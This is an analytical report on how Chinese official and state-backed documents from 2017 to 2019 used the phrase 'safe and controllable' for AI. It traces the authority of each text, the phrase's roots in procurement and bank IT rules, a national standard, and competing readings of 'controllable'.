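# "Safe and controllable" AI in Chinese official documents, 2017 to 2019

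## Which documents are these, and how much authority did each have?

"Safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*, 安全可控) is a phrase from Chinese technology policy. Between 2017 and 2019, Chinese leaders and state-backed experts applied it to artificial intelligence, usually in the longer form "safe, reliable and controllable". The longer form appears in the national AI plan of 2017, in the state news agency's account of a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping, and in the preamble to principles that a national expert committee issued in June 2019. Three weeks earlier, a research academy in Beijing had released its own principles, including a call for research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (no unintended harm) and security (protection against hostile acts), so English translators have to choose between them, and their choices differ.

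These four texts differ a good deal in standing.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Addressees | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2017, public on 20 July | New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 Plan") | State Council, China's cabinet | Provincial governments, ministries, central institutions | Instruction to state bodies |
| 31 October 2018 | Xi Jinping's speech at a Politburo study session | Xinhua, as a news report | Politburo members and officials at all levels | Political direction, not law |
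| 25 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | A research academy with universities, institutes and an industry alliance | People who research, develop, use and govern AI | Voluntary |
| 17 June 2019 | Governance Principles | Expert committee set up by the science ministry | Everyone involved in AI development | Guidance without penalties |

In writing on AI safety, an *accident* is unintended harm caused by a badly designed or badly specified system. *Misuse* is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, which may be working as its makers planned. *General AI*, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all of those tasks. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese word for "controllable" does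 not necessarily refer to loss of control in this sense, since officials used the word for other technology before they used it for AI.

### The 2017 Plan

The State Council finished *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project at the American think tank New America that translates Chinese digital policy. The plan's covering notice is number 35 in that year's series of State Council documents. In it, the State Council asked every provincial-level government, every ministry and all the institutions it directly controls to "carefully implement" the plan.

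That meant ministries and provinces had to act on the plan, but companies had no comparable duty. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017), an entry in an English-language portal of Chinese law, classes the plan as "Government policy" and lists it as nationwide in scope and still valid. Rules for companies were to come later, and the State Council gave 2025 as its target for the "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations".

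State bodies did act, issuing plans and policies of their own. The industry ministry produced a three-year action plan in December 2017. In April 2018, the education ministry addressed a plan for universities to education departments across the country. The ministry explained in the opening lines that it had written the plan specifically to implement Document No. 35 (*AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET). *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) also lists an implementation plan from Shanghai and early AI policy documents from Guangdong, Fujian, Hubei and several other provinces.

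The State Council issued the plan under its own name alone. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of its translators, wrote in their part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, that it was "clearly driven" by the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, and by the science bureaucracy around it. They read the plan partly as an effort to keep those officials relevant. The division of labour in its last chapter fits this reading. A leading small group on science and technology reform, one of the coordinating bodies through which Xi exercises power, received overall charge, while a new office inside the science ministry got the daily work. Triolo and Goodrich count 15 other agencies in that office, and three organisations from the People's Liberation Army with seats there.

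In his part of the same brief, Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, compared the plan to a "Santa's list" of objectives with little on how to reach them. He argued that its drafters had included several sections, phrases and terms to placate parts of a bureaucracy that works by consensus, and not for any policy effect, but he did not say which ones. He also warned against dismissing the exercise as paperwork, because officials spend real political capital on drafting a State Council plan and considerable resources follow. Both points apply to "safe, reliable and controllable". Its presence in the plan shows that the phrase was acceptable across the Chinese government, but not that anyone had a programme for carrying it out.

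Later history supports this caution, at least for these years. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. The science ministry led, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that later wrote the country's first binding rules on algorithms, played only a marginal role.

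### Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo

The Politburo is the leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party, and its members sometimes meet to hear an expert lecture on one subject. On 31 October 2018, Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured them on AI, and Xi Jinping gave a speech as the Party's general secretary. Xi called for officials to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of a text from Xinhua, the state news agency.

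DigiChina's *Forum*, a later collection of expert comment, notes that Xinhua's report is also the fullest public account of what Xi said. The report is almost all indirect speech, introduced by verbs such as "stressed" and "pointed out". Anyone who quotes Xi on controllable AI in 2018 is therefore quoting a news agency's summary of a longer speech, and should allow for that when an argument depends on the exact wording or word order.

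A speech of this kind has political authority but creates no legal duty. Political authority counts for a lot in China. The State Council, for example, opened the 2017 Plan by stating that it had drawn the plan up to meet the requirements of the Party's Central Committee as well as its own. The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes, wrote in 2007 that study sessions serve to send signals to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders, advance policy and improve the leaders' image. In his remarks on AI, Xi explicitly addressed lower officials, telling "leading cadres at all levels" to study the technology and increase policy support for it.

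CSET's translators estimate that sessions take place about every six weeks under Xi. The second one on AI was not held until 2025, so the 2018 session showed real but rare attention from the top leadership. In it, Xi endorsed an existing formula, since the State Council had used the same three adjectives in the 2017 Plan 15 months earlier.

### The Beijing AI Principles and the academy behind them

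"Beijing" in the title of the Beijing AI Principles refers to the city, not to the Chinese government as it often does in journalism. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) lists no ministry among the bodies that jointly unveiled the 15 principles. Those bodies were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

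The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), and the lead drafter was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the accompanying note. The note gives the date as 25 May. Some English accounts give 28 May, which cannot be right because Xinhua reported the event on 26 May. Xinhua mistakenly called Zeng the "BAAI director". He ran BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety, while BAAI's dean was Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University.

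BAAI was six months old at the time. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) credits its founding in November 2018 to the science ministry and the Beijing city government, with backing from the two universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii and Xiaomi. Beijing Daily names the city's science commission and Haidian, a Beijing district with many technology firms, but not the ministry. The accounts are easy to reconcile, because Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, reported for Peking University that Wang Zhigang, by then science minister, attended the founding with Beijing's mayor, and that the academy came under the "direction and support" of the city and district governments.

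The academy's funding is partly public. DigiChina reports that it receives government money and data, but gives no figure for either. The Beijing Daily account of its first three years is mostly about papers, patents and a very large AI model, which is a reasonable indication of what the city wanted from it. Researchers on its scholars programme get generous stipends and, according to Huang, may pursue any project not on an unpublished list of excluded topics.

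The Beijing AI Principles can accurately be called "state-backed", but "official" fits them only loosely. Public authorities founded, funded and directed the lead institution, and its partners included two state universities and the state academy of sciences. But no government body issued the text, private companies supported it through their league, and none of the bodies involved had the power to impose it on other developers. In 2020, DigiChina wrote of the text's "potential to guide future regulation", which implies that it did not yet regulate anything.

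The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) also had an audience outside China. Zeng told Xinhua that the principles showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", and a German data-protection journal had reprinted them in English by October 2019. Because the text was written partly for foreign readers, it is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials were telling one another.

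### The expert committee and the Governance Principles

The Governance Principles came from a body closer to the government. The science ministry created the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee in early 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019), relying on the committee's chairman, puts this in March; Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, has February. Its job was to research policy recommendations and look for areas of international cooperation. Liu calls it "the AI branch of the Chinese government", and that is far too grand. It was an advisory group of seven people:

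- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the chairman, a specialist in innovation policy
- Huang Tiejun of Peking University
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Li Renhan of Shanghai University
- Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi of Megvii, a company known for face recognition

An older committee has a similar name, which causes some confusion. The science ministry announced this Strategic Advisory Committee in November 2017 to advise on AI research plans and projects. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 27 members, most of them senior scientists and engineers. The committee included Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, and Xue Lan, who also sat on the later committee.

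The seven experts drafted the *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019) with some outside help. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to their first meeting. The eight principles are meant for everyone with a part in AI development, or "all stakeholders" in the English version that state media carried. The text contains no penalties or deadlines, and the committee named nobody to enforce it. Where the experts wanted something stricter, they told developers and users to obey existing laws and standards.

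Even so, the science ministry treated the Governance Principles as its own. Wang Zhigang, the minister, announced in May 2019 that the committee was drafting them. According to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019), vice-minister Li Meng spoke at BAAI's annual conference in October and listed the committee and its principles among the ministry's achievements, as proof of China's "basic attitude" to responsible AI. The Beijing AI Principles came with no comparable claim to represent the country. The Governance Principles can therefore be called "official", even though they were not binding.

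The two sets of principles came partly from the same people and organizations. Zeng led the drafting of the first and sat on the committee that wrote the second. Huang headed the academy that released the first and sat on the same committee, though the academy's release note names only Zeng as leading the drafting. Megvii backed the academy and had a seat on the committee. The science ministry, which had also led the work on the 2017 Plan, backed both sets. Agreement between the two 2019 texts should therefore not count as two separate Chinese opinions. Differences between them are more informative, because some of the same people worked on both within a month, once for an academy and once for a ministry.

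## What does "safe and controllable" mean in Chinese policy, and where did the phrase come from?

Chinese regulators wanted "safe and controllable" bank software years before the State Council wanted safe and controllable AI. The phrase had a fairly specific meaning then, mostly to do with suppliers, and that meaning is important for understanding the AI texts. The English translation also hides some of the phrase's ambiguity, because *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure".

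### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes more exact Chinese terminology, uses a British example to show how this can hide a change in policy. The UK government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later changed "Safety" in the name to "Security". English readers could tell that the institute's mission had shifted. In Chinese, both names would contain *anquan*, so readers would not see the change.

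*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and a neighbouring word often shows which is meant. The 2017 Plan contains *guojia anquan* (national security), *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) and *shipin anquan* (food safety), which are all unambiguous. The meaning is less clear when *anquan* stands alone or next to *kekong* ("controllable"). Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, told Sixth Tone for *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that it is sometimes unclear which sense is meant in a policy document.

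Translators have disagreed over whether *anquan* in the 2017 Plan means "safe" or "secure". In the original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), a sentence in the section on supervising and evaluating AI ends 确保把人工智能发展规制在安全可控范围内. Word for word, that is roughly "ensure that the development of AI is regulated within an *anquan*-and-controllable range". DigiChina's translators wrote that AI development should fall within "the sphere of secure and controllable". A reader who retranslated the section in 2017 wrote "to ensure that AI development remains safe and controllable", and complained that DigiChina had used "security" throughout the section without working out from context which word was right.

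"Safe" is a better choice than "secure" here, although the context doesn't settle the question. The sentence itself is about AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and neither concern involves hostile attack. Other parts of the section favour "secure", since it opens with national security and the protection of secrets, and the State Council later asks for better cybersecurity in AI products. Even "safe" does not have its engineering sense here, because a machine can function perfectly and still put people out of work.

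DigiChina's translators were not consistent either. Near the start of the same document, they translated the three-part formula as "safe, reliable, and controllable". Someone reading only the English could easily conclude that the State Council had separate policies on safe AI and secure AI, but the Chinese uses the same word in both places.

Both English versions also lose the verb *guizhi* (规制), which means to regulate, or to keep within bounds by rules. Its object is the *development* of AI, not an AI system. So in this sentence, developing AI is the activity that has to stay controllable, and the state is the obvious candidate to control it.

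Translating *anquan* as "security" can also mislead. In 2019, New America published excerpts in English from a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI *anquan*, using "security" for the term. A passage tracing fears about AI from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017 therefore reads as a history of "security issues", though most English-speaking readers would consider those fears a matter of safety.

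Some statistical evidence also suggests that the senses blend. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps which words occur together in American, European and Chinese policy texts on AI. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* links the vocabulary of technical administration with that of political control, and the paper concludes that the word is "operationally synonymous" with keeping social order. The mapping supports the idea that Chinese drafters use *anquan* across topics that Americans and Europeans keep apart. It doesn't establish that the word is synonymous with keeping order, because counting which words occur together cannot show what an official meant by any one of them.

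### From network equipment to bank software

The phrase *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable") had been in use for at least five years by 2013, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). The policy behind it goes back to at least 2007. Under rules from that year, Chinese authorities graded information systems from 1 to 5 by their importance to national security, social order and the economy. Systems at level 3 or above, including those of banks and telecommunications companies, had to use security products from purely Chinese companies and based on Chinese intellectual property, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016).

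The worry was dependence on American suppliers. Chinese commentators called eight of them the "Eight Guardian Warriors": Cisco, IBM, Google, Qualcomm, Intel, Apple, Oracle and Microsoft. In 2012 a committee of the US House of Representatives warned that China might spy through network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The China Project points out that Chinese readers could naturally have the same worry about Cisco routers and Microsoft operating systems in China. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance reached the press the same week Xi Jinping met Barack Obama in California. After that, safe and controllable networks became a priority across much of the Chinese government. In 2016 Xi was still complaining that China was "under others' control in core technologies of key fields".

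The banking regulator was the first to attach numerical targets to the phrase. In a September 2014 circular, it told banks to raise the share of safe and controllable products in their information technology by at least 15% a year, to a minimum of 75% by 2019 (Mondaq, *China Banking IT Regulation Tightened Up*). A second circular, with detailed lists, followed in December 2014. The Chamber's footnotes date it to December 2015, which must be a mistake, because the regulator published an explanation of it in February 2015 and KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) places both circulars in 2014.

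The regulator also wrote a definition. A safe and controllable product was one that could meet the banks' information security needs and whose technical, outsourcing and supply-chain risks were "controllable". That is circular, but it does show that the regulator wanted control over *risks*, in particular the risks of relying on an outside company. The real content was in an annex. Depending on the product, a supplier might have to:

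- hold Chinese intellectual property rights in it
- file the source code with the regulator
- use Chinese encryption
- do research and servicing inside China

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, officials admitted informally that they took "safe and controllable" to mean local manufacture, local storage of source code and local research. The Chamber represents companies that stood to lose from such requirements, so it had a strong reason to stress the protectionist side of the rules. However, the requirements in the annex support the same interpretation.

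Foreign companies objected, above all to handing over source code. Eighteen trade associations wrote to the Party's leading group on cyberspace in January 2015, and 31 did so in April. The American government questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization in March, and the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, raised them with Premier Li Keqiang in April. China soon suspended the rules, and in June it promised to withdraw them and consult on a new draft.

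Officials kept using the phrase after the rules ended. In October 2015 the insurance regulator published draft rules that also called for safe and controllable technology. By April 2016 it had removed the demands for Chinese intellectual property and Chinese-developed encryption, but it kept the requirements to keep data in the country and use domestic certifiers. The Chamber also found the phrase in rules on credit reporting, e-commerce, telecommunications and healthcare. Officials evidently liked it partly because they could change what it required without changing the wording.

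### The security reviews of 2017

Meanwhile the government was building a more general system of security reviews. The National Security Law of 2015 provided for reviews of a range of foreign business activities, under a broad definition of national security. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 required operators of critical infrastructure to submit a purchase for review if it might affect national security. Neither law explained how a review would work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures for the reviews in February 2017 and the final version in May. The measures took effect on 1 June, five weeks before the State Council finished the 2017 Plan.

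The stated purpose, in DigiChina's *Interim Security Review Measures for Network Products and Services* (2017), is to raise the "secure and controllable levels" of those products and services. A committee under the regulator sets policy, while accredited outside bodies assess the products. They can use laboratory tests, site visits, online monitoring and background investigations. Article 4 contains the nearest thing to a definition, a list of five risks for reviewers to examine:

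1. Security risks in the product or service itself, and the risk that someone will illegally control it, interfere with it or interrupt it.
2. Supply-chain risks while companies make, test, deliver and support the product and its key components.
3. The risk that the supplier will use its position to collect, store, process or use information about users illegally.
4. The risk that the supplier will exploit users' dependence on the product to harm cybersecurity or the users' own interests.
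5. Any other risk to national security.

Most of the listed risks come from people. The second, third and fourth come from suppliers, and the first is largely about intruders and saboteurs. A product that goes wrong without a human adversary fits only under "security risks in the product itself", if anywhere. The fifth item lets the authorities add any other risk they choose.

The final list is somewhat narrower than the February draft. The regulator removed "unfair competitive practices" from the fourth risk and the public interest from the last, leaving national security. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, had concluded from the draft that the phrase expressed an interest in protecting consumers as well as in stopping hackers. The final list still includes users' interests, so that conclusion mostly holds.

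A Chinese company could fail any of the five criteria in Article 4, since none of them depends on where a supplier comes from. In practice, foreign suppliers had more to fear. While the measures were still in draft, The China Project warned that reviewers might find Huawei's equipment more "controllable" than Cisco's, whether or not they said so.

### How a national standard measures controllability

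The fullest official definition of "safe and controllable" is in the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), which was published in September 2018 and took effect in April 2019. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which companies don't have to follow unless another rule or a contract requires it. The Chinese title contains *anquan kekong*, which the official English title translates awkwardly as "controllability evaluation index for security".

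The standard covers any hardware, software, system or service that can collect, store, process, transmit, control, exchange or display data. An AI system would qualify, although the drafters were plainly thinking of more ordinary products. Further parts of the standard apply the scheme to particular products. *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018) covers central processing units, Part 3 covers operating systems, *GB/T 36630.4-2018* (2018) covers office suites and *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018) covers general-purpose computers.

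The drafters then define the goal through three rights that a user has against a supplier. These rights closely match risks named in the 2017 measures.

| The user's right | What the supplier must not do | Closest risk in Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data | Obtain the user's data without authorisation | Illegal collection or use of user information |
| Control of the product | Control or manipulate the product over a network without authorisation | Illegal control, interference or interruption |
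| Choice of product | Exploit the user's dependence, for example by forcing updates, refusing security support or maliciously cutting off supply | Exploitation of users' reliance on the product |

The drafters then identify when in a product's life each right is at risk. Data is at risk from collection to destruction, and control of the product can be lost during research, production, supply or maintenance. To protect both, the supplier has to show that the product does what the supplier claims and that the related services follow the rules. The first requirement matters for AI because a system that behaved in ways its maker had never described would fail it, even if nobody intended the behaviour. But the drafters included it to guard against hidden functions, such as a back door that sends data to the supplier.

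An evaluation starts when a user applies for one. The evaluators ask the supplier for samples, documents and other evidence, check that these are good enough, and form a team, adding a group of experts if needed. They then choose methods and a timetable, carry out the assessment on site, and analyse the results.

Scoring has two levels. Evaluators first check any "priority" items, which depend on the type of product. If a product fails one of these, it scores 0 and the evaluation stops. The standard's example is a processor that a court has found to infringe someone's intellectual property, where the supplier has not properly resolved the matter. Presumably the drafters included this because customers might lose their supply of chips in a lawsuit, though it seems a strange thing to count against controllability.

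A product that gets past the priority items goes on to the general ones, which fall into three groups:

- **Research and production.**
- **Supply chain.** Evaluators consider whether the supplier can keep delivering, whether its core team is stable, whether the main components are themselves safe and controllable, and whether each link in the chain is traceable.
- **Operation and maintenance.** Evaluators consider how promptly and for how long the supplier can provide service, and how it handles the user's data at each stage.

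The standard also contains some reassurance for foreign companies. Evaluators must use non-discriminatory criteria, score similar products by the same rules and respect the supplier's intellectual property. These terms are very different from the 2014 bank rules, which required suppliers to own Chinese intellectual property and hand over source code. The items on continuous supply could still favour domestic companies, since an American supplier might have to stop deliveries on its government's orders.

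Six weeks after the standard came out, Xi told the Politburo that AI must be "secure, reliable, and controllable." At the time, the state's newest formal definition of "safe and controllable" was about preventing suppliers from interfering with their customers' computers.

### "Independently controllable" is a different demand

A second phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independently controllable"), often appears in the same documents and is easy to confuse with the first. It refers to technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. An imported product that passes the right tests can in principle be safe and controllable, but it cannot be independently controllable in the full sense because someone abroad still owns the design or makes the parts.

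Xi made this distinction himself in an April 2016 speech on cybersecurity, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes at length. He told officials to sort technologies into groups: those that China could import and that would be safe and controllable; those it could import, learn from, and rework; those it could develop jointly with others; and those it had to develop by itself. In this grouping, "safe and controllable" describes technology that China can safely buy from abroad.

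The city of Beijing's software industry plan, issued that August, is an example of the more demanding policy. A section whose heading the Chamber translates as "Indigenous and Controllable Technical Innovation" called on government, the military, banks and telecommunications companies to move from replacing single products to "total system substitution".

Officials have not consistently kept the two phrases apart. The 2014 bank rules required Chinese intellectual property in the name of "safe and controllable" technology. In July 2016 the Party and the State Council jointly set a target for 2025 of ending reliance on others for core technology and forming a "secure and controllable" information technology industry. That is a goal of self-reliance, although it uses the other phrase. The two phrases do differ in meaning in Xi's speech and in the 2018 standard, but elsewhere readers have to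 check what the document requires.

### What "controllable" could mean for AI

Neither the 2017 Plan nor the 2019 principles explain what "controllable" means when applied to AI. Three readings are plausible, and they differ over who has control and what could go wrong.

The slogan alone is weak evidence that Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI, since regulators had asked for controllable bank software with no thought of it escaping. People in AI safety may still most readily take it to mean that humans must keep control of the machine. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reads it this way. In *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of its newsletter, it took an official's use of "safe, reliable, and controllable" in a 2025 essay as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. Documents with more specific wording beside the slogan are better evidence,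 such as the Chinese statement at the United Nations in *AI Safety in China #23*, which called for AI "kept under human control at all times".

The procurement history suggests another meaning, that users, or China as a whole, must keep control of the technology they use. The danger is that a foreign supplier, or the government behind it, could spy through a product, interfere with it or cut it off. Applied to AI, this would cover chips, software frameworks and cloud services at least as much as the behaviour of a model. This is the only one of the three readings supported by an official definition from these years. It also fits the 2017 Plan's statement that China lagged in high-end chips and core algorithms. But it fits poorly with the sentence about employment and social ethics, because a fully Chinese AI industry could disrupt both.

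The third possibility is that the *state* must keep control over how people use AI and what AI produces. The danger would then be disorder: illegal content, social disruption, or an industry that moves faster than its regulators. This reading fits the verb *guizhi* in the 2017 Plan, and later rules give it some support. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research that found content safety to be the common theme of Chinese AI regulation, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a Chinese standard that requires AI providers to monitor what users type. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreigners not to assume that the Chinese term for AI safety means the same thing as their own.

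The same system can be safe and controllable on one of these readings and not on another. Suppose a Chinese ministry buys an American language model that always obeys its operators and shuts down on command. The model passes on the first reading because people control it, but fails on the second because the supplier could withdraw it. If the ministry replaces it with an equally obedient Chinese model that will discuss any political subject, the supplier problem goes away, but the censors will object.

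The readings are compatible, and an official may well have had more than one in mind. A single policy tool can also serve several of these purposes. In his interview with Sixth Tone, Ding gives the example of the register of algorithms that China introduced in March 2022. He counts it as a security measure but thinks regulators could one day use it to govern general AI. The phrase is still in use. The State Council included *anquan kekong* in the general requirements of its "AI Plus" policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), without defining it there.

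## What did the 2017 development plan say about safety?

The State Council put most of the 2017 Plan's safety material in one paragraph of the first chapter and two passages of the fifth. The rest of the plan's six chapters mainly cover research, industry, talent and public services. The safety passages are still worth reading closely because later officials kept repeating their vocabulary.

### Three uses of "controllable"

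The word *kekong* (可控, "controllable") occurs three times in the Chinese text of the State Council's plan, each time next to *anquan* or in a list with it.

| Place in the plan | Chinese | Fairly literal English | What is to be controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, on the uncertainties of AI | 安全、可靠、可控发展 | safe, reliable, controllable development | The development of AI |
| Chapter 2, on the overall approach | 应用上安全可控 | safe and controllable in application | Applications of AI |
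| Chapter 5, on supervision | 安全可控范围内 | within a safe and controllable range | The range within which the state keeps AI's development |

Two of the three uses of "controllable" concern the development of a country or an industry. None concerns a particular AI system, so the plan never uses the word to demand that a person be able to correct or stop a machine. The line about applications comes closest, but it's the last of three goals for long-term research, after being ahead in theory and occupying the "commanding heights" of technology. Alongside those goals, "safe and controllable" could easily refer to national strength, and the older meaning of not being dependent on a supplier fits well.

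The plan never uses *zizhu kekong* ("independently controllable"), which would have been a plainer way to call for freedom from foreign suppliers. The term's absence counts against reading the whole plan as concerned only with that freedom.

Chinese leaders used the three-part formula for years. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) concluded from the context that they had national security in mind, along with China's own control of the technology, and were not talking about whether AI systems were technically safe. He is right that technical safety was not the formula's main point in the 2017 Plan, but "national security" is too narrow, because the Plan's first use of the formula follows a list of social problems.

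### The harms on the list

The State Council named four problems: AI might change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, violate personal privacy, and challenge the norms of international relations. These problems would in turn affect government administration, economic security, social stability and global governance. DigiChina's translation has "legal and social theories" where the Chinese has law and social *ethics*, so someone reading only the English would miss one of the four.

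An AI system that works perfectly could cause all four of these problems, not just unemployment. A face-recognition camera, for example, invades privacy by recognising faces. The paragraph opens with the "uncertainties" of AI, meaning uncertainty about where the technology will take society. It does not mention uncertainty about what a given machine will do next.

Wang Zhigang, then a vice-minister of science, explained the plan to the press two days after its release. His ministry had led the work on it, so his account is a good guide to what the drafters meant, though press briefings simplify. According to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), he compared AI to "other new technology" and named unemployment, damage to social ethics and challenges to the principles of international relations as risks. He described safety supervision as a way to deal with "misbehaviors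 such as data misuse, infringement of privacy and moral transgression", all of which are things that people and companies do. Wang also wanted faster work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. Xinhua's report doesn't specify the problems there, but they presumably include crashes and injuries.

Employment, the near-term concern in the supervision passage, was a reasonable worry. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that automation might displace a fifth of China's manufacturing jobs, or about 100 million workers, by 2030. It also cites reports that robots had already replaced 200,000 workers in the southern city of Dongguan. The State Council had a fairly full answer: lifelong learning, vocational courses, research on which skills new jobs would need, and help for people who did simple repetitive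 work or had lost their jobs to AI.

The plan was vaguer about social ethics, its long-term concern. It did not define the term or explain why it would matter more later on. It called for a "multi-level" structure for ethical judgement, an ethical framework for cooperation between people and machines, and a code of conduct for AI product designers. Its last chapter also told officials to guide public opinion as a way to help the country better meet AI's social, ethical and legal challenges.

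Sheehan notes that when the Party's leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, the official explainer still referred to harms to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations.

### The proposed supervision and evaluation system

By 2025, China was to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities", in DigiChina's translation. "Control" here is *guankong* (管控), a different word from *kekong*, and usually refers to authorities managing and restricting something. The target was therefore for the authorities to be able to manage AI. The State Council did not explain how to tell whether China had reached it.

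The plan describes the system meant to provide the capability in a single paragraph, the fourth of six "guarantee measures" in the fifth chapter. The paragraph opens with national security and secrets. The State Council then asked for safeguards covering people, technology, equipment and management, and for a mechanism to monitor AI safety and give early warning.

It's not clear what the warnings would be about. The next sentence in the Chinese text is about forecasting and tracking trends in the technology and the industry. That suggests warnings about disruptive developments in the field more than about dangerous behaviour by deployed systems, though the wording allows both.

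The State Council also wanted an "open and transparent" supervision system with two tiers of equal weight, one holding designers accountable and the other supervising use. (DigiChina's English translation is muddled here, but the Chinese is clear.) If a delivery robot knocked someone over, for example, the first tier would deal with whoever wrote faulty navigation software, and the second with a company that ran the robot on a crowded pavement it was never meant for. For this to work, investigators would have to trace the injury to someone's decision. Elsewhere, the chapter calls for a system of traceability and accountability, along with research on civil and criminal liability.

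Under the plan, supervision would cover the whole process, from algorithm design through product development to use. In principle, regulators could examine an algorithm before anyone had built a product with it. The State Council did not tell them what to look for or give them the power to refuse approval.

The plan relied on self-discipline by companies, backed by punishment. It called for heavier penalties for abusing data, violating privacy and breaching ethics, the same misconduct that Wang described to Xinhua. It proposed no penalty for releasing an unreliable system. It also called for research on AI cybersecurity and better protection of AI products, which would help against attackers.

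The most technical part of the paragraph is about evaluation. The State Council wanted systematic tests and indicators for AI designs, products and systems, covering:

- complexity
- risk
- uncertainty
- interpretability, or how far people can understand why a system produced a given result
- potential economic impact

This is the best evidence in the plan of an interest in technical safety. The passage concerns AI systems themselves, and a test of interpretability makes sense only if people might fail to understand a system they have built. A test of uncertainty could likewise reveal that a system behaves unpredictably. But economic impact fits poorly with the other four, since it depends on the market as much as on the system. The mixture looks more like a general product appraisal than a safety test. Interpretability also appears in the research chapter as a scientific goal for machine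 learning, alongside strong generalisation, meaning good performance on cases unlike those in the training data.

The plan provides for testing facilities. The supervision paragraph includes a test platform shared across fields, "AI security certification", and assessment of the "key performance" of products and systems. In the research chapter, one of five planned national platforms is for basic data and safety testing. It would hold public data and standard test sets, and its builders would develop models and tools for testing the safety of algorithms and platforms. The State Council wanted all five platforms open to civilian and military users.

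The State Council did not make certification compulsory, choose a body to issue certificates or describe a product that should fail. Certification could have given the system some force if, for example, hospitals or city governments had to buy certified products. One of the plan's basic principles was that companies should have the main role in choosing technical approaches and setting product standards, so the firms being tested would have had a large say in what counted as passing.

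Triolo and Webster, in their part of the translators' brief by Creemers and colleagues, called the recognition that AI needed regulation, law and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted". That seems fair for the summer of 2017, especially given the ideas of design accountability and interpretability tests. Creemers's "Santa's list" complaint also fits this paragraph of the plan well, because it lists sensible institutions to build but gives no instructions for building them.

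### Growth targets and police work

The plan's economic goals are much more exact than its safety goals.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries | China's intended position | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | Level with the most advanced countries | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some technologies and applications | First AI laws and a system of norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety |
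| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More complete laws, norms and policies |

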